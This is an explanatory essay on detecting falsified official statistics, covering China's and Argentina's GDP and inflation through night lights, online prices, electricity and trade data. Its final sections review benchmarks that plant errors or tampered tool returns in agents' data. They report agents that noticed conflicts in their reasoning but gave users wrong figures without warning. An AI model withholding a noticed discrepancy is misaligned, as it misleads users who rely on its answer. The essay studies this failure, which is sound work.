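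Their measure of the gap is also questionable. Subtracting light from GDP assumes the two should grow at the same rate. Henderson and colleagues give this some support with their long-run β of 1.15, but they also estimate that the noise in light has more than three times the variance of the errors in poor countries' GDP. Most changes in such a gap therefore probably come from the light. If a government that reduces corruption also spends more on street lamps, the gap shrinks even if the government reports its statistics no more honestly.

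### China and its cities

Researchers disagree about whether China's official figures overstate or understate its growth. The 2018 version of Martinez's paper places China among the countries whose reported growth most exceeds the growth estimated from night lights. His correction lowers China's total growth between 1992 and 2008 from more than 230 percent to slightly less than 150 percent. He also lists studies that found no manipulation in China or concluded that its growth may be understated, including a 2017 study by Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin.

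Night lights alone can't settle whether China's official growth figures are accurate, because the answer depends heavily on the elasticity. Gibson and colleagues report that China's light has doubled about every ten years, or 7.2 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, this accounts for economic growth of 2.2 percent a year. With their provincial elasticity of 0.66, it accounts for 4.7 percent, and if light grows 1.15 times as fast as output, as in Henderson and colleagues' long-run estimate, it accounts for 6.3 percent. None of these figures includes the growth that occurs when light doesn't change. A researcher who prefers a high elasticity and includes that growth could conclude that the official figures are too low.

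Martinez's average is also an imperfect fit for China. Dividing the official 2019 growth rate of 6.1 percent by 1.35 gives 4.5 percent, which implies an overstatement of 1.6 percentage points. The tax data and economic indicators for 2012 to 2016 supported an overstatement of about 1 point.

Comparing cities within China avoids some differences between countries. In *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared reported GDP with night lights in 292 Chinese cities from 2011 to 2019. They estimate that local governments overstated growth by 2.3 percentage points on average, and a second calculation based on national GDP gave the same figure.

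Wang and colleagues mainly studied what happened when a city government began to publish economic news on WeChat, China's largest social media platform. On average, joining WeChat was associated with 0.49 points less overstatement, but the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. A clearer pattern appeared when they compared cities by civic engagement, measured by how often residents sued the government or commented on its message boards. Where engagement was one standard deviation above average, joining was associated with about 1.3 points less overstatement. Where it was one standard deviation below, joining was associated with about 0.35 points more. Posts with actual economic data were associated with less overstatement and purely promotional posts with more, which fits the idea that citizens can check a claim only if it contains numbers.

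The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain because the paper defines its measure of overstatement in two ways. The main text describes it as the logarithm of a ratio, reported GDP divided by the GDP that light implies. The supplement gives the formula as the logarithm of GDP divided by the logarithm of light. Under the supplement's formula, a city with a GDP of 100 billion yuan and a light total of 1,000 would score 3.7 if GDP is in yuan and 0.7 if it is in billions of yuan. Such a score cannot be read in percentage points, so the published effects are right only if the researchers actually used the logarithm of the ratio.

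The average overstatement of 2.3 points is also hard to reconcile with the gap between provincial and national GDP. If all cities had overstated their growth by that much every year, their combined reported GDP would have been more than 20 percent too high by 2019. Chen and colleagues found that the provinces' combined GDP exceeded the national figure by a fairly steady 5 percent from 2006. This difference may be partly because the national figure is also too high, or because a simple average gives a small city as much weight as Shanghai. An agent that quotes the 2.3-point figure should describe it as an average across cities and shouldn't subtract it from China's national growth rate.

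## Comparing official figures with prices, electricity and trade records

Besides satellites, sources of evidence outside the statistical office include the records of shops, power companies, railways and foreign customs offices, which tend to rise and fall with the economy. A government has little reason to falsify a record that few people look at, and often can't falsify one that somebody else keeps.

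In *Juking the Stats*, Wallace (2014) quotes a US diplomatic cable from 2007 about Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier. Li called GDP figures "man-made" and said he judged the economy of Liaoning province by its electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans. He trusted the freight figures because the railway charged by weight.

### Online prices and Argentina's inflation

After Argentina's government took control of the consumer price index in 2007, it put pressure on economists who published their own estimates, and in 2011 it threatened several with large fines and prison. But people abroad could still read prices on supermarket websites. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) used a program that checked one supermarket's website in each of five Latin American countries every day between October 2007 and March 2011, and recorded the price of every product sold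 there. In most cases the supermarket was the country's largest.

Cavallo first calculated the average daily price change within each category of goods, such as milk, of which the Argentine shop sold 781 varieties:

category change = (product of all ratios of today's price to yesterday's price)^(1 / number of products)

He then multiplied the daily changes together to get an index for each category, and combined the categories using the weights from the official consumer price index. (For Venezuela he had no categories and averaged all products directly.) Finally, he compared the result with the official indices for food, drink and household products, so that both sides covered the same kinds of goods. The average annual inflation rates were:

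| Country | Online | Official | Correlation of annual rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 20.1% | 8.4% | 0.84 |
| Brazil | 4.7% | 5.9% | 0.09 |
| Chile | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.97 |
| Colombia | 4.9% | 3.7% | 0.89 |
| Venezuela | 27.4% | 29.4% | −0.08 |

The two averages are within 2 points of each other in every country except Argentina, where they are almost 12 points apart. The close match in the other four countries makes the Argentine result convincing, because it shows that the method can reproduce official inflation. In Brazil and Venezuela, however, the online and official rates hardly moved together, so one shop's prices can match average inflation over several years and still be a poor guide to any single year. The Brazilian shop had only 15 percent of the market, and its prices came from Rio de Janeiro, which makes up about 17 percent of the national index.

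Argentina's online and official inflation rates moved together, but at very different levels. If the online prices had come from an unrepresentative shop, the timing would probably have differed too. Cavallo also measured inflation at a second supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers, and for 597 products that had been under government price controls. Both rates were far above the official rate. Even when he kept only the product with the lowest inflation in each narrow category, the annual rate was often twice the official one.

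His most telling comparison uses a basket of 45 basic foods, for which the statistical office had published the exact quantities. By March 2011 the basket's online price had risen by 91 percent, while its official price had risen by 31 percent. In March 2008 Argentine farmers blocked roads in a strike over export taxes, and food became scarce. The basket's online price jumped and later came back down, but its official price barely changed.

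Cavallo found that he could closely imitate the official index by taking a third of each day's online inflation. He suggests that officials changed only the final total, which would have involved fewer people than changing individual prices. His explanation is less certain than the size of the gap between official and online inflation, because a close imitation doesn't show how officials produced the original, and Aragão and Linsi's interviewees described a team that replaced individual prices in early 2007.

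Supermarket websites also leave out rents and most services. Cavallo's categories cover 49 percent of the Argentine consumer price index and only 28 to 31 percent in Brazil, Chile and Colombia. This doesn't affect his main comparison, since he left the same items out of the official index, but it matters if an analyst treats online inflation as the inflation rate of the whole country. In Argentina, though, the missing items can't explain the low official figure. Supermarket prices rose by 20.1 percent a year, so the price of everything else would have had to fall by about 2.4 percent a year for overall inflation to match the official 8.5 percent.

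An agent can't use Cavallo's index to check Argentina today, because his website, Inflación Verdadera, stopped publishing one in February 2018.

### What higher inflation does to real growth

Argentina's government also understated the rise in the GDP deflator, though by less than the rise in consumer prices. The deflator and the official consumer price index moved closely together until 2006, but from 2007 the deflator rose considerably faster. Cavallo's explanation is that the public rarely follows the deflator, and that using the official consumer price index would have produced real growth figures that nobody believed. The deflator still rose more slowly than online prices. When he used online prices to deflate nominal GDP, growth in March 2011 was 0.5 percent instead of the official 10 percent. He calls this estimate a lower bound.

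Suppose an agent finds evidence that Marenia's prices rose by 6 percent in year 2 and not by the official 4 percent. With the published GDP of 112, real growth is 1.12 / 1.06 − 1, or 5.7 percent. With the component sum of 107, it is 1.07 / 1.06 − 1, or 0.9 percent:

| Nominal GDP in year 2 | Prices up 4% | Prices up 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 112 (published total) | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| 107 (sum of components) | 2.9% | 0.9% |

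The two problems together would account for almost all of Marenia's reported growth. But the right-hand column assumes that all prices in the economy rose by 6 percent. If the evidence comes from supermarket websites and covers half of household consumption, it covers only about 29 percent of GDP. If prices for everything else rose by the official 4 percent, the deflator rises by 4.6 percent, and real growth is 7.1 percent with the published total or 2.3 percent with the component sum. The agent should say which of these assumptions it made.

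Kerola, in *In search of fluctuations*, applied the same idea to China, whose real growth had been remarkably stable. She took nominal GDP and the official price indices as given and used them to build alternative deflators. A 2021 Bank of Finland blog post that cites her paper compares official and alternative growth with China's target of doubling real GDP by 2020. Official growth fell 6 percentage points short, and the alternative estimate more than 20. After 2012, the gap between the two was on average twice as large in the fourth quarter as in the first. This is suspicious because annual growth targets fall due at the end of the year. A real burst of public spending in December would not explain the wider gap if both estimates start from the same nominal GDP.

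However, the size of such gaps varies from quarter to quarter. In the third quarter of 2025, China's nominal GDP grew by 3.7 percent and real GDP by 4.8 percent, which implies that prices fell by about 1 percent. BOFIT (2025), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, estimated that real growth in that quarter was only 0.1 percentage points below the official rate. Its estimate for the fourth quarter was 3.3 percent, 1.2 points below the official rate.

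### Electricity and the political calendar

In early 2009, during the global financial crisis, China's electricity production was 10 percent lower than a year earlier, yet official GDP growth had slowed only to 6.8 percent. Many observers suspected falsification. But heavy industry uses far more electricity per unit of output than the rest of the economy, so a slump in exports could have caused at least part of the gap.

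Wallace therefore looked for a pattern that honest causes would be less likely to produce. GDP makes headlines and helps decide which officials get promoted, but hardly anyone notices electricity data. If local officials inflate GDP for the sake of their careers, the gap between the two growth rates should widen when careers are at stake. He calculated it for 30 Chinese provinces from 2000 to 2009:

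gap = GDP growth − electricity growth

He then found that the gap was about 1 percentage point larger in years when a province got a new governor or party secretary, after controlling for industrial growth, income and the size of the service sector. In quarterly data from 2001 to 2008, the increase was 1 to 1.5 points or slightly more.

The timing of the gap between GDP growth and electricity growth is more informative than its size. In the quarterly data, GDP growth was on average 0.5 points below electricity growth in years with a change of leader and 2.9 points below it in the years after one. An analyst who looked only at the size of the gap would have concluded that the provinces understated their growth.

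Real economic activity could also follow the political calendar. Chang and colleagues found that Chinese local governments built more infrastructure when growth fell short, and departing leaders might do the same. But making steel and cement takes a lot of electricity, so a building boom should narrow the gap between reported growth and electricity use, at least if the materials come from the same province. A boom in services would widen the gap, but Wallace's result held when he controlled for services and construction. Beijing may also promote leaders after good years, but real growth should normally raise electricity use too. The evidence for manipulation is good, although it concerns provinces and doesn't show that national GDP was wrong by the same amount.

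An analyst can't rely on a fixed relationship between electricity use and output in a single country. Suppose an economy has 40 units of industry and 60 of services, and industry uses four times as much electricity per unit of output. If industry grows by 2 percent and services by 12 percent, GDP grows by 8 percent but electricity use by only 4.7 percent. Greater efficiency has a similar effect. If every firm's output grows by 8 percent and every firm needs 3 percent less electricity per unit, total use rises by 4.8 percent. So if Marenia reported 7.7 percent growth and its electricity use rose by 4.7 percent, an agent would need data on industries and efficiency before it could treat the difference as a warning sign.

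### What households buy

As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on food. Economists call the relationship between total spending and the share spent on a good an Engel curve. Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu (2014), in *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth*, used it to check China's inflation and consumption growth. In simplified form, their equation for food is:

food share = a + β × ln(total spending / price level) + γ × ln(food prices / price level) + other factors

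For food, β is negative. If the official price level is too low, households look richer than they are and seem to spend a larger share of their budget on food than expected. Dividing the excess share by β gives the error in the price level.

Marenia's nominal household consumption rose from 60 to 63, or 5 percent. Suppose food takes 40 percent of it and β is −0.14, which roughly matches the Chinese estimates. If consumer prices rose by 4 percent, real consumption grew by about 1 percent and the food share should fall by 0.13 percentage points. If prices rose by 6 percent, real consumption shrank by about 1 percent and the share should rise by 0.13 points. A household survey would have to measure the food share very precisely to tell these two cases apart, so the method needs data on many regions, goods and years.

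Nakamura and colleagues used data on urban households' spending in China's provinces from 1995 to 2011, covering food as a whole and 14 kinds of food. They found that official figures were too smooth, understating consumption growth in some years and overstating it in others. They estimate that urban consumption grew by more than 10 percent in every year from 1996 to 2002, faster than the official rate, and then shrank in 2007 and 2008, when official growth remained high. According to *Do Chinese government inflation data hold up to scrutiny* (2016), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, prices fell by 8 or 9 percent a year between 1995 and 2000, when official inflation was about zero, and rose by 15 to 20 percent a year in 2007 and 2008, when the official rate was about 5 percent.

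These numbers are extreme, since prices that fall by 8.5 percent a year for five years end up more than a third lower. By the 2014 version's estimates, official inflation was too high by an average of 4 percent from 1995 to 2002, or 6 percent with data from a separate household survey. The direction of the error is therefore better established than its size.

A change in tastes would make the comparison unreliable, because households might buy less food for reasons unrelated to income. Nakamura and colleagues answer that the same pattern appears in grain's share of food spending, in restaurant meals (whose share rises with income) and in clothing, so tastes would have had to change in many areas at once. Errors in the relative price of food are a more serious concern. In 2007 a pig disease caused a pork shortage, and pork prices rose by 87 percent in a year. When the researchers assumed that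 the official error was entirely in food prices, their estimate of the error shrank but remained substantial.

Nakamura and colleagues argue that officials have less reason to tamper with household spending data because the data get little attention. But the data come from the same statistics bureau as the inflation rate, so they are less independent than supermarket prices collected from abroad. The study is also weak evidence of falsification, because a government that wanted to look successful would be unlikely to hide a consumption boom, as the official figures did in the late 1990s. New and better products are hard to include in a price index, and similar research found that US inflation was overstated too. Nakamura and colleagues consider measurement problems the more likely explanation.

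### What trading partners record

When a German firm sells a machine to China, both German and Chinese customs record the sale. Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2019) used other countries' reported exports to China in *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures* as a measure of Chinese imports that the Chinese government can't alter. Imports usually follow the economy because firms need materials and households buy foreign goods. Across 165 countries, the correlation between import growth and GDP growth was almost 0.8 for those with the best-rated statistics and 0.36 for those with the worst-rated. China's was about 0.6, higher than its poor rating would predict.

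Imports are still a noisy measure, so Fernald and colleagues used them to choose among 14 Chinese indicators. They removed the long-run trend from each series and tried all 16,383 possible combinations. For each combination they extracted the movement that its indicators had most in common, and tested how well it predicted imports. Some of the typical prediction errors, in standard deviations of import growth, were:

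| Indicator | Error |
|---|---|
| Bank lending | 0.93 |
| GDP | 0.85 |
| Electricity | 0.68 |
| Li Keqiang's three indicators | 0.61 |
| All 14 indicators | 0.56 |
| Best six indicators | 0.50 |

GDP was only the ninth-best single indicator. Lending did badly, probably because China's banks lend more when the government wants to fight a slowdown. Fernald and colleagues prefer the China Cyclical Activity Tracker, an index that combines eight series and leaves out GDP. Official growth was far too smooth after 2013 compared with this index. By mid-2019, however, the two gave the same signal, so they found no sign that GDP overstated activity at that point.

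The method can't detect a constant exaggeration. If true growth is 6, 4 and 5 percent and the government reports 8, 6 and 7, both series have the same ups and downs, and removing the trend removes the 2 extra points.

Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2025) at the Federal Reserve Board also support the recent official figures in *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent*. Their index combines trading partners' exports with Chinese data on industry, retail and property. It shows growth falling by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovering, while official growth hardly moved. From 2020 to the end of 2024 it follows official GDP closely, at about 5 percent in the latest quarters. This is good evidence that the official series no longer smooths out booms and slumps, but weaker evidence that the growth rate is 5 percent, because Barcelona and colleagues assume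 that official GDP gives the right long-run trend.

Partner data also have problems. Many goods bound for China pass through Hong Kong, so Fernald and colleagues add together exports to both places. This method still counts goods that Hong Kong re-exports elsewhere, such as to Vietnam, as Chinese imports. Chinese factories also import parts for products they sell abroad, so a boom in American demand can raise China's imports even if Chinese households spend no more.

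Imports can also stagnate while output grows if a country starts making what it used to import. China's government has promoted self-reliance, and Barcelona and colleagues report that real imports were flat in recent years while exports surged. *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker*, the San Francisco Fed's page on the index, says that partner trade was probably more informative before about 2018, when trade disputes began to disrupt it.

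This weakens the tracker too. VoxChina's *Verifying China's COVID-19 Recovery Using the FRBSF China CAT* points out that all of the tracker's components come from within China, and that trading partners' exports were the outside check on them. One component is fixed asset investment, the series whose collapse in 2025 is in dispute. The tracker put activity in the year to the end of 2025 about half a standard deviation below trend, but a false fall in reported investment would lower it just as a real one would.

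Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) compares estimates of GDP growth for 2025. The official rate was 5 percent, BOFIT's estimate was about 1 percentage point lower, and Rhodium Group's was below 3 percent. An agent should report each estimate with its method rather than average them.

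## Whether agents notice wrong numbers in their data

An analyst who compares Marenia's growth with its electricity use or night lights already suspects that the figures may be wrong. An agent usually starts without any suspicion, because the user has only asked how fast Marenia grew. To help the user, it has to notice the problem on its own and then mention it. Several research groups have studied both steps by planting errors in agents' data. None studied figures that a government had falsified, and in most of their experiments the agent could still have found the correct value.

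### Errors in the table

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested how well language models analyse tables that contain errors. Data science experts collected clean public tables and wrote questions with a single correct answer, such as the average fare per mile in a list of taxi rides. This gave 53 tasks. Other experts wrote programs that altered up to 10 percent of a table's rows, always so that a calculation that ignored the errors would go wrong. The models received the whole table and could run Python code. Some of the results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

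| Table | Example of the error | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | | 98.1 | 84.9 | 100 |
| Missing data | An empty cell | 37.7 | 73.6 | 50.9 |
| Bad values | A fare of −1 | 41.5 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Outliers | A resting heart rate of 220 | 60.4 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| Inconsistent formatting | "22 lbs" and "22 pounds" | 73.6 | 73.6 | 79.2 |
| Inconsistent logic | A ride that ends before it starts | 30.4 | 44.6 | 41.1 |

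Gu and colleagues highlight a 59 percent drop in accuracy for o4-mini, but this figure matches only its results on tables with inconsistent logic. Its accuracy averaged 62 percent across the five types of error, a drop of 38 percentage points.

The error in Marenia's accounts is of the last type, which was the hardest for all three models. A GDP total that doesn't match its components is the same kind of error as a body mass index that doesn't match a person's height and weight. The models also had help that an agent normally lacks, because their instructions listed all five types of error to watch for.

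For each altered table, the only right treatment was to work out the correct value from other cells or, if that was impossible, to drop the row. Neither works for Marenia, where GDP for the year the user is asking about could be 107 or 112. The scoring also ignored whether the model told the user about the problem, so a model could get full marks after silently dropping a suspicious row. It got no marks if it reported the problem but gave no number.

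Gu and colleagues also varied the length of the tables from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments). Accuracy stayed roughly stable with code but fell to nearly zero at the longest length without it, probably because the models worked through the tables row by row. However, code also let models apply standard routines, such as deleting incomplete rows, without working out what was wrong. With code, o4-mini solved 68 percent of the tasks that required deleting rows but only 45 percent of those that required deriving a value from other cells, a task closer to checking national accounts.

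Newer models have not solved the benchmark. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, tested five on 313 of these tables, 53 of them clean. With code, the scores ranged from 32.6 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 59.7 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Counted the same way, o4-mini's 2025 results come to about 68 percent. None of the five was among the strongest models of 2026, so the comparison doesn't show how those would do.

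A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates finding an error from dealing with it. They took 154 altered tables and gave three models the original table, a version that marked every relevant error, or a version that people had already repaired. With code, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Original | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
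| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

Marking the errors improved results by only 8 to 11 points, and even that could be due to chance. Part of the remaining gap may come from the markers, which put text into cells where a program expects a number. Still, the models clearly had trouble deciding what to do about errors even when they knew where the errors were. An agent that checks official statistics has an easier task here, because it should report a conflict and leave the repair to someone with more evidence.

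The position of an error also mattered. When GPT-5 Mini had to list the faulty rows without using code, it found all of them 43.9 percent of the time if they were near the top of the table and 60.6 percent if they were near the bottom. The other two models showed the same pattern, and all three did worse when the faulty rows were far apart. In a table that begins with the oldest year, an agent that only reads the figures would therefore be more likely to miss an error in the early years. When the models used code, these effects were smaller and statistically uncertain.

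Qwen Plus found every relevant error in 78.7 percent of tables when Zhang and colleagues combined five readings with the rows in different orders, compared with 58.9 percent when all five readings used the same order. But with the rows shuffled, it also raised many false alarms. In 13 of the altered tables no error affected the answer, yet the model listed suspect rows for 10 of them. This is a serious weakness for work with official statistics, where honest figures often disagree and a false alarm can sound like an accusation.

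### Wrong tool returns with a correct table behind them

An agent can also get a wrong result from a tool when the underlying data are correct. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) presents ToxicBench, a benchmark for this case. Suppose an agent runs a program to find the store with the highest revenue, and the correct result is Store B with $450,000. Software between the tool and the agent changes the store to Store A and leaves the revenue figure the same. The agent sees no error message, but it can still open the original table and find the right store.

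Each task ran once with clean tool returns and once with one altered return. Across 118 tasks, a GPT model succeeded in 92 to 99 percent of the clean runs and 59 to 67 percent of the others, depending on the framework (the software that connects the model to its tools). The altered return reached the agent in only 74 to 86 percent of the runs meant to include it, so agents that saw it did worse than these averages suggest.

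On a smaller set of 34 numerical tasks, Tao and Yin compared models from three companies. With altered returns the success rates were:

| Model | LangGraph | smolagents | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 62% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 85% | 82% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38% | 53% | 68% |

With clean returns, every combination scored at least 97 percent except Qwen with smolagents, which scored 62 percent. Claude did best in all three frameworks, but the framework mattered about as much as the model. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate was almost twice as high with smolagents as with LangGraph. A model's good result in one framework is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in another.

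Swapped labels, as in the store example, are hard to catch because every number remains plausible. In Marenia's accounts, government purchases grew by 13.3 percent in year 2 and investment by 8 percent. If a tool returns these figures with the labels swapped, the agent reads that investment grew by 13.3 percent. An agent that checks only for impossible or extreme values will miss the error, since both growth rates occur in the data. To catch it, the agent has to go back to the table and see that investment rose from 25 to 27, or 8 percent.

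In practice, swapped labels did no more damage than wrong amounts. Averaged over nine combinations of model and framework, agents succeeded 59 percent of the time when labels were swapped and 50 percent when the tool returned the correct amount multiplied by some factor. A simple recalculation would have exposed the wrong amounts, but agents looked up fresh evidence only about a fifth of the time after either kind of altered return.

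### Why a second check may not help

An obvious remedy is to make the agent check its work. Tao and Yin tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 118 tasks:

| Method | Success with altered returns |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Two independent attempts, using the second answer | 100% |
| Second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% |
| The same, plus a checklist of common errors | 97% |

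The plain second attempt did at least as well as the instructions to verify. Its apparent advantage may not be real, because the automatic scorer seems to have underrated the simple instruction to verify. When people graded 20 of the tasks, the agent with that instruction scored 100 percent, up from 80 under the automatic scorer, and tied with the plain second attempt.

The second attempt worked because the software altered only the first suitable tool result, so later calls returned clean data whether or not anyone had told the agent to be careful. A controlled test with 24 tasks on public tables confirms this. When the second round returned clean data, agents that started over were right 48 times out of 48, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right 47 times. When the second round returned the wrong value again, neither group got any right.

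Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which the software altered each suitable return with a probability of 25 to 100 percent. In 101 of them, the agent looked up fresh evidence and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of these cases, every check returned altered data. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but the researchers could automatically identify the correct answer in only one of them. So most of these agents probably never saw the evidence they needed.

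A falsified GDP figure resembles the most extreme version of this experiment. Marenia's database will return 112 however often the agent queries it. Repeating the query is a good way to catch a copying error or a fault in the agent's own program, but it can't expose a figure that was already false at the source.

### Plausible figures and absurd ones

Agents are much more likely to accept a wrong value if it is plausible. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second agent that summarises documents, and a program that does arithmetic. They measured:

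adoption rate = answers that use the planted value / cases in which the agent received the planted value

For web search they used 418 factual questions and rewrote the results to support a wrong answer. If the question was who the German chancellor is, the plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The unrelated one was "11", the correct answer to a different question. The average adoption rates were:

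| Planted error | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Search: plausible wrong answer | 68.0% |
| Search: invented name or implausible number | 36.9% |
| Search: answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% |
| Summary: false version of a main claim | 40.1% |
| Arithmetic: result wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% |
| Arithmetic: result wrong by a larger factor | 24.5% |

The 68.0 percent figure is the most relevant to official statistics, since a government that wants to exaggerate growth would publish a plausible number such as 7.7 percent, not 77 percent. Adoption was also higher for facts that change quickly (76.6 percent) than for facts that never change (59.7 percent), and economic figures change often.

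A high adoption rate isn't always a fault, because an agent searches the web partly because it doesn't know the answer, and then has little choice but to rely on what it finds. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. In 56.4 percent of these cases, the model still replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one from the search results.

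Stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the questions, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong search results 52 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 59 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 49 percent each. The margins of error are about 10 points or more, so these results don't support a ranking. When the models had answered correctly without search, they switched to the wrong results in 33 to 40 percent of cases. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, which was already available in September 2026.

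In the arithmetic results, agents seem to resist errors that they can recognise without a tool. They adopted the program's number 15 percent of the time when it had the wrong sign, compared with 56 percent when the sign was right. The rate was 13 percent for simple additions and 57 percent for logarithms. This is mildly encouraging for Marenia, because a simple sum reveals the conflict in its accounts, although the agent still has to think of doing it.

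Longer tasks gave the errors more chances to spread. Yang and colleagues had six models look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. When both tools returned correct results, the models answered correctly 98 to 99 percent of the time. When both returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to between 20 and 26 percent.

### Noticing without telling

An agent that accepts a wrong figure may have noticed the problem and kept it from the user. For six of the models, Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that came before the final answer, in cases where the agent had adopted a plausible wrong value. Two Qwen models provide their full reasoning:

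| Model and tool | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning mentions the correct value | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Think, arithmetic | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, arithmetic | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |

In most of the arithmetic cases, the correct number appeared in the agent's reasoning, but the agent still gave the user the wrong one.

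The GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, and often provide nothing. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in 14.6 percent of the search cases. The model may have noticed fewer problems than the Qwen models, or it may have noticed problems that its summaries left out.

The first column of the table somewhat overstates how often the models recognised the wrong value, because it also counts remarks about rounding, formatting or a failed program. The table also leaves out cases where an agent noticed the wrong value and rejected it, so it can't show how often noticing leads to a correct answer. In the arithmetic task, agents were instructed to use the program and to finish with a line containing the final answer, which some may have taken as an order to report the program's result.

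Warnings were also rare across all 14 models. In the search and arithmetic tasks, 4.2 percent of the answers with a planted value included a warning to the user, or 1.5 percent excluding Muse-Glimmer-30B. That model warned users in about half of its search cases, so agents can evidently tell users about a conflict.

Agents that give financial advice show the same gap between noticing and acting. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replayed conversations between ten investors and an agent that recommended shares from a list of ten. Each conversation had 23 turns and ran once with correct market data and once with manipulated data, which included false risk scores and biased headlines. The seven models recommended shares that were too risky for the investor in 65 to 93 percent of turns with manipulated data, compared with 46 to 78 percent with correct data. The rate was high even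 with correct data partly because the list was so short.

In 1,563 turns with manipulated data, the agents never questioned whether the data were reliable. In about 5 of 230 turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the risk scores were reversed, but it still relied on them. Wu and colleagues point out that developers design agents to base their answers on tool data, so this lack of doubt is expected.

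*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the study with eight models, adds a test in which an agent compared the market data with what the model already knew. This check flagged the manipulation in 99 to 100 percent of turns, but the recommendations were no more suitable than before. A check on official statistics would likewise be of little use to the reader of the answer if its result stayed in the agent's log.

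Small manipulations were also harder to detect. A program compared each risk score with its true value and flagged only differences of more than one point on the five-point scale. It caught every case of the full manipulation. When Wu and colleagues shifted scores by no more than one point and left the headlines unchanged, the program caught nothing, but the recommendations still changed 61 percent as much as under the full manipulation. A government that adds one point to growth each year would be similarly hard to catch for an agent that looks only for large discrepancies.

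### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried several ways of making agents less credulous. The simplest was to add an instruction about tool returns that conflict with other information. The first told the agent to compare the return with its own knowledge, the second to verify it with more tool calls, and the third to disclose the conflict to the user. The average results for six models were:

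| Instruction | Adoption, search | Adoption, summaries | Adoption, arithmetic | Accuracy with correct search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

All three instructions helped a little. Telling models to compare figures with their own knowledge reduced adoption of wrong numbers most in search and summaries, but it also made one model, Qwen3-30B, distrust correct search results, and its accuracy fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent. Yang and colleagues think the best compromise is the instruction to verify.

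Their ranking doesn't carry over directly to falsified statistics. A model's memory is a bad check on an official figure, because both often come from the same source. More searches may only turn up more copies of the figure, unless the agent is told to look for independent evidence such as tax revenue or trading partners' records. The instruction to disclose comes closest to what a user of official statistics needs, but the adoption rate is a poor measure of how well it works. An answer that gives the planted value with a clear warning can still count as adoption, even though "the official rate is 7.7 percent, but the components don't add up" is the right answer for Marenia.

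Labels had a modest effect. When each search result was labeled as having low reliability and the instructions told the agent to consider the label, adoption fell from 75.4 to 70.3 percent. A high-reliability label left it almost unchanged, at 74.9 percent. Naming Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source made little difference, but none of the labels named a government, whose figures agents may treat differently. A reliability label also requires someone to have already judged the figure.

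Further training gave mixed results. One method used pairs of responses to the same wrong search result to train three models to prefer the response that resisted it. This lowered adoption of wrong results by 1 to 5 points. Training on examples of successful resistance raised adoption in two of the three models, by about 10 points in one. The training sets contained only a few hundred examples, so the results don't rule out a large developer doing better.

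The models did contain usable information about the errors. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models after the models had received a result from the arithmetic program. The classifier distinguished correct from wrong results almost perfectly. When the researchers strengthened this internal signal, the models generally adopted wrong results less often, but strengthening it too much also made them less accurate when the program was right.

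### When the source itself is false

In each of these experiments the researchers knew the correct answer, and the agent usually had some way of reaching it. With a falsified official figure, that way is often closed:

| Experiment | Where the agent could find help | The same place for a falsified GDP figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Other cells in the table | The components may conflict with the total, but either could be wrong |
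| Tao and Yin | The original table | The original table contains the false figure |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's memory or its own arithmetic | The model has probably memorised the official figure |
| Wu and colleagues | The model's knowledge of the companies | General knowledge may cast doubt on the growth rate but can't supply the true one |

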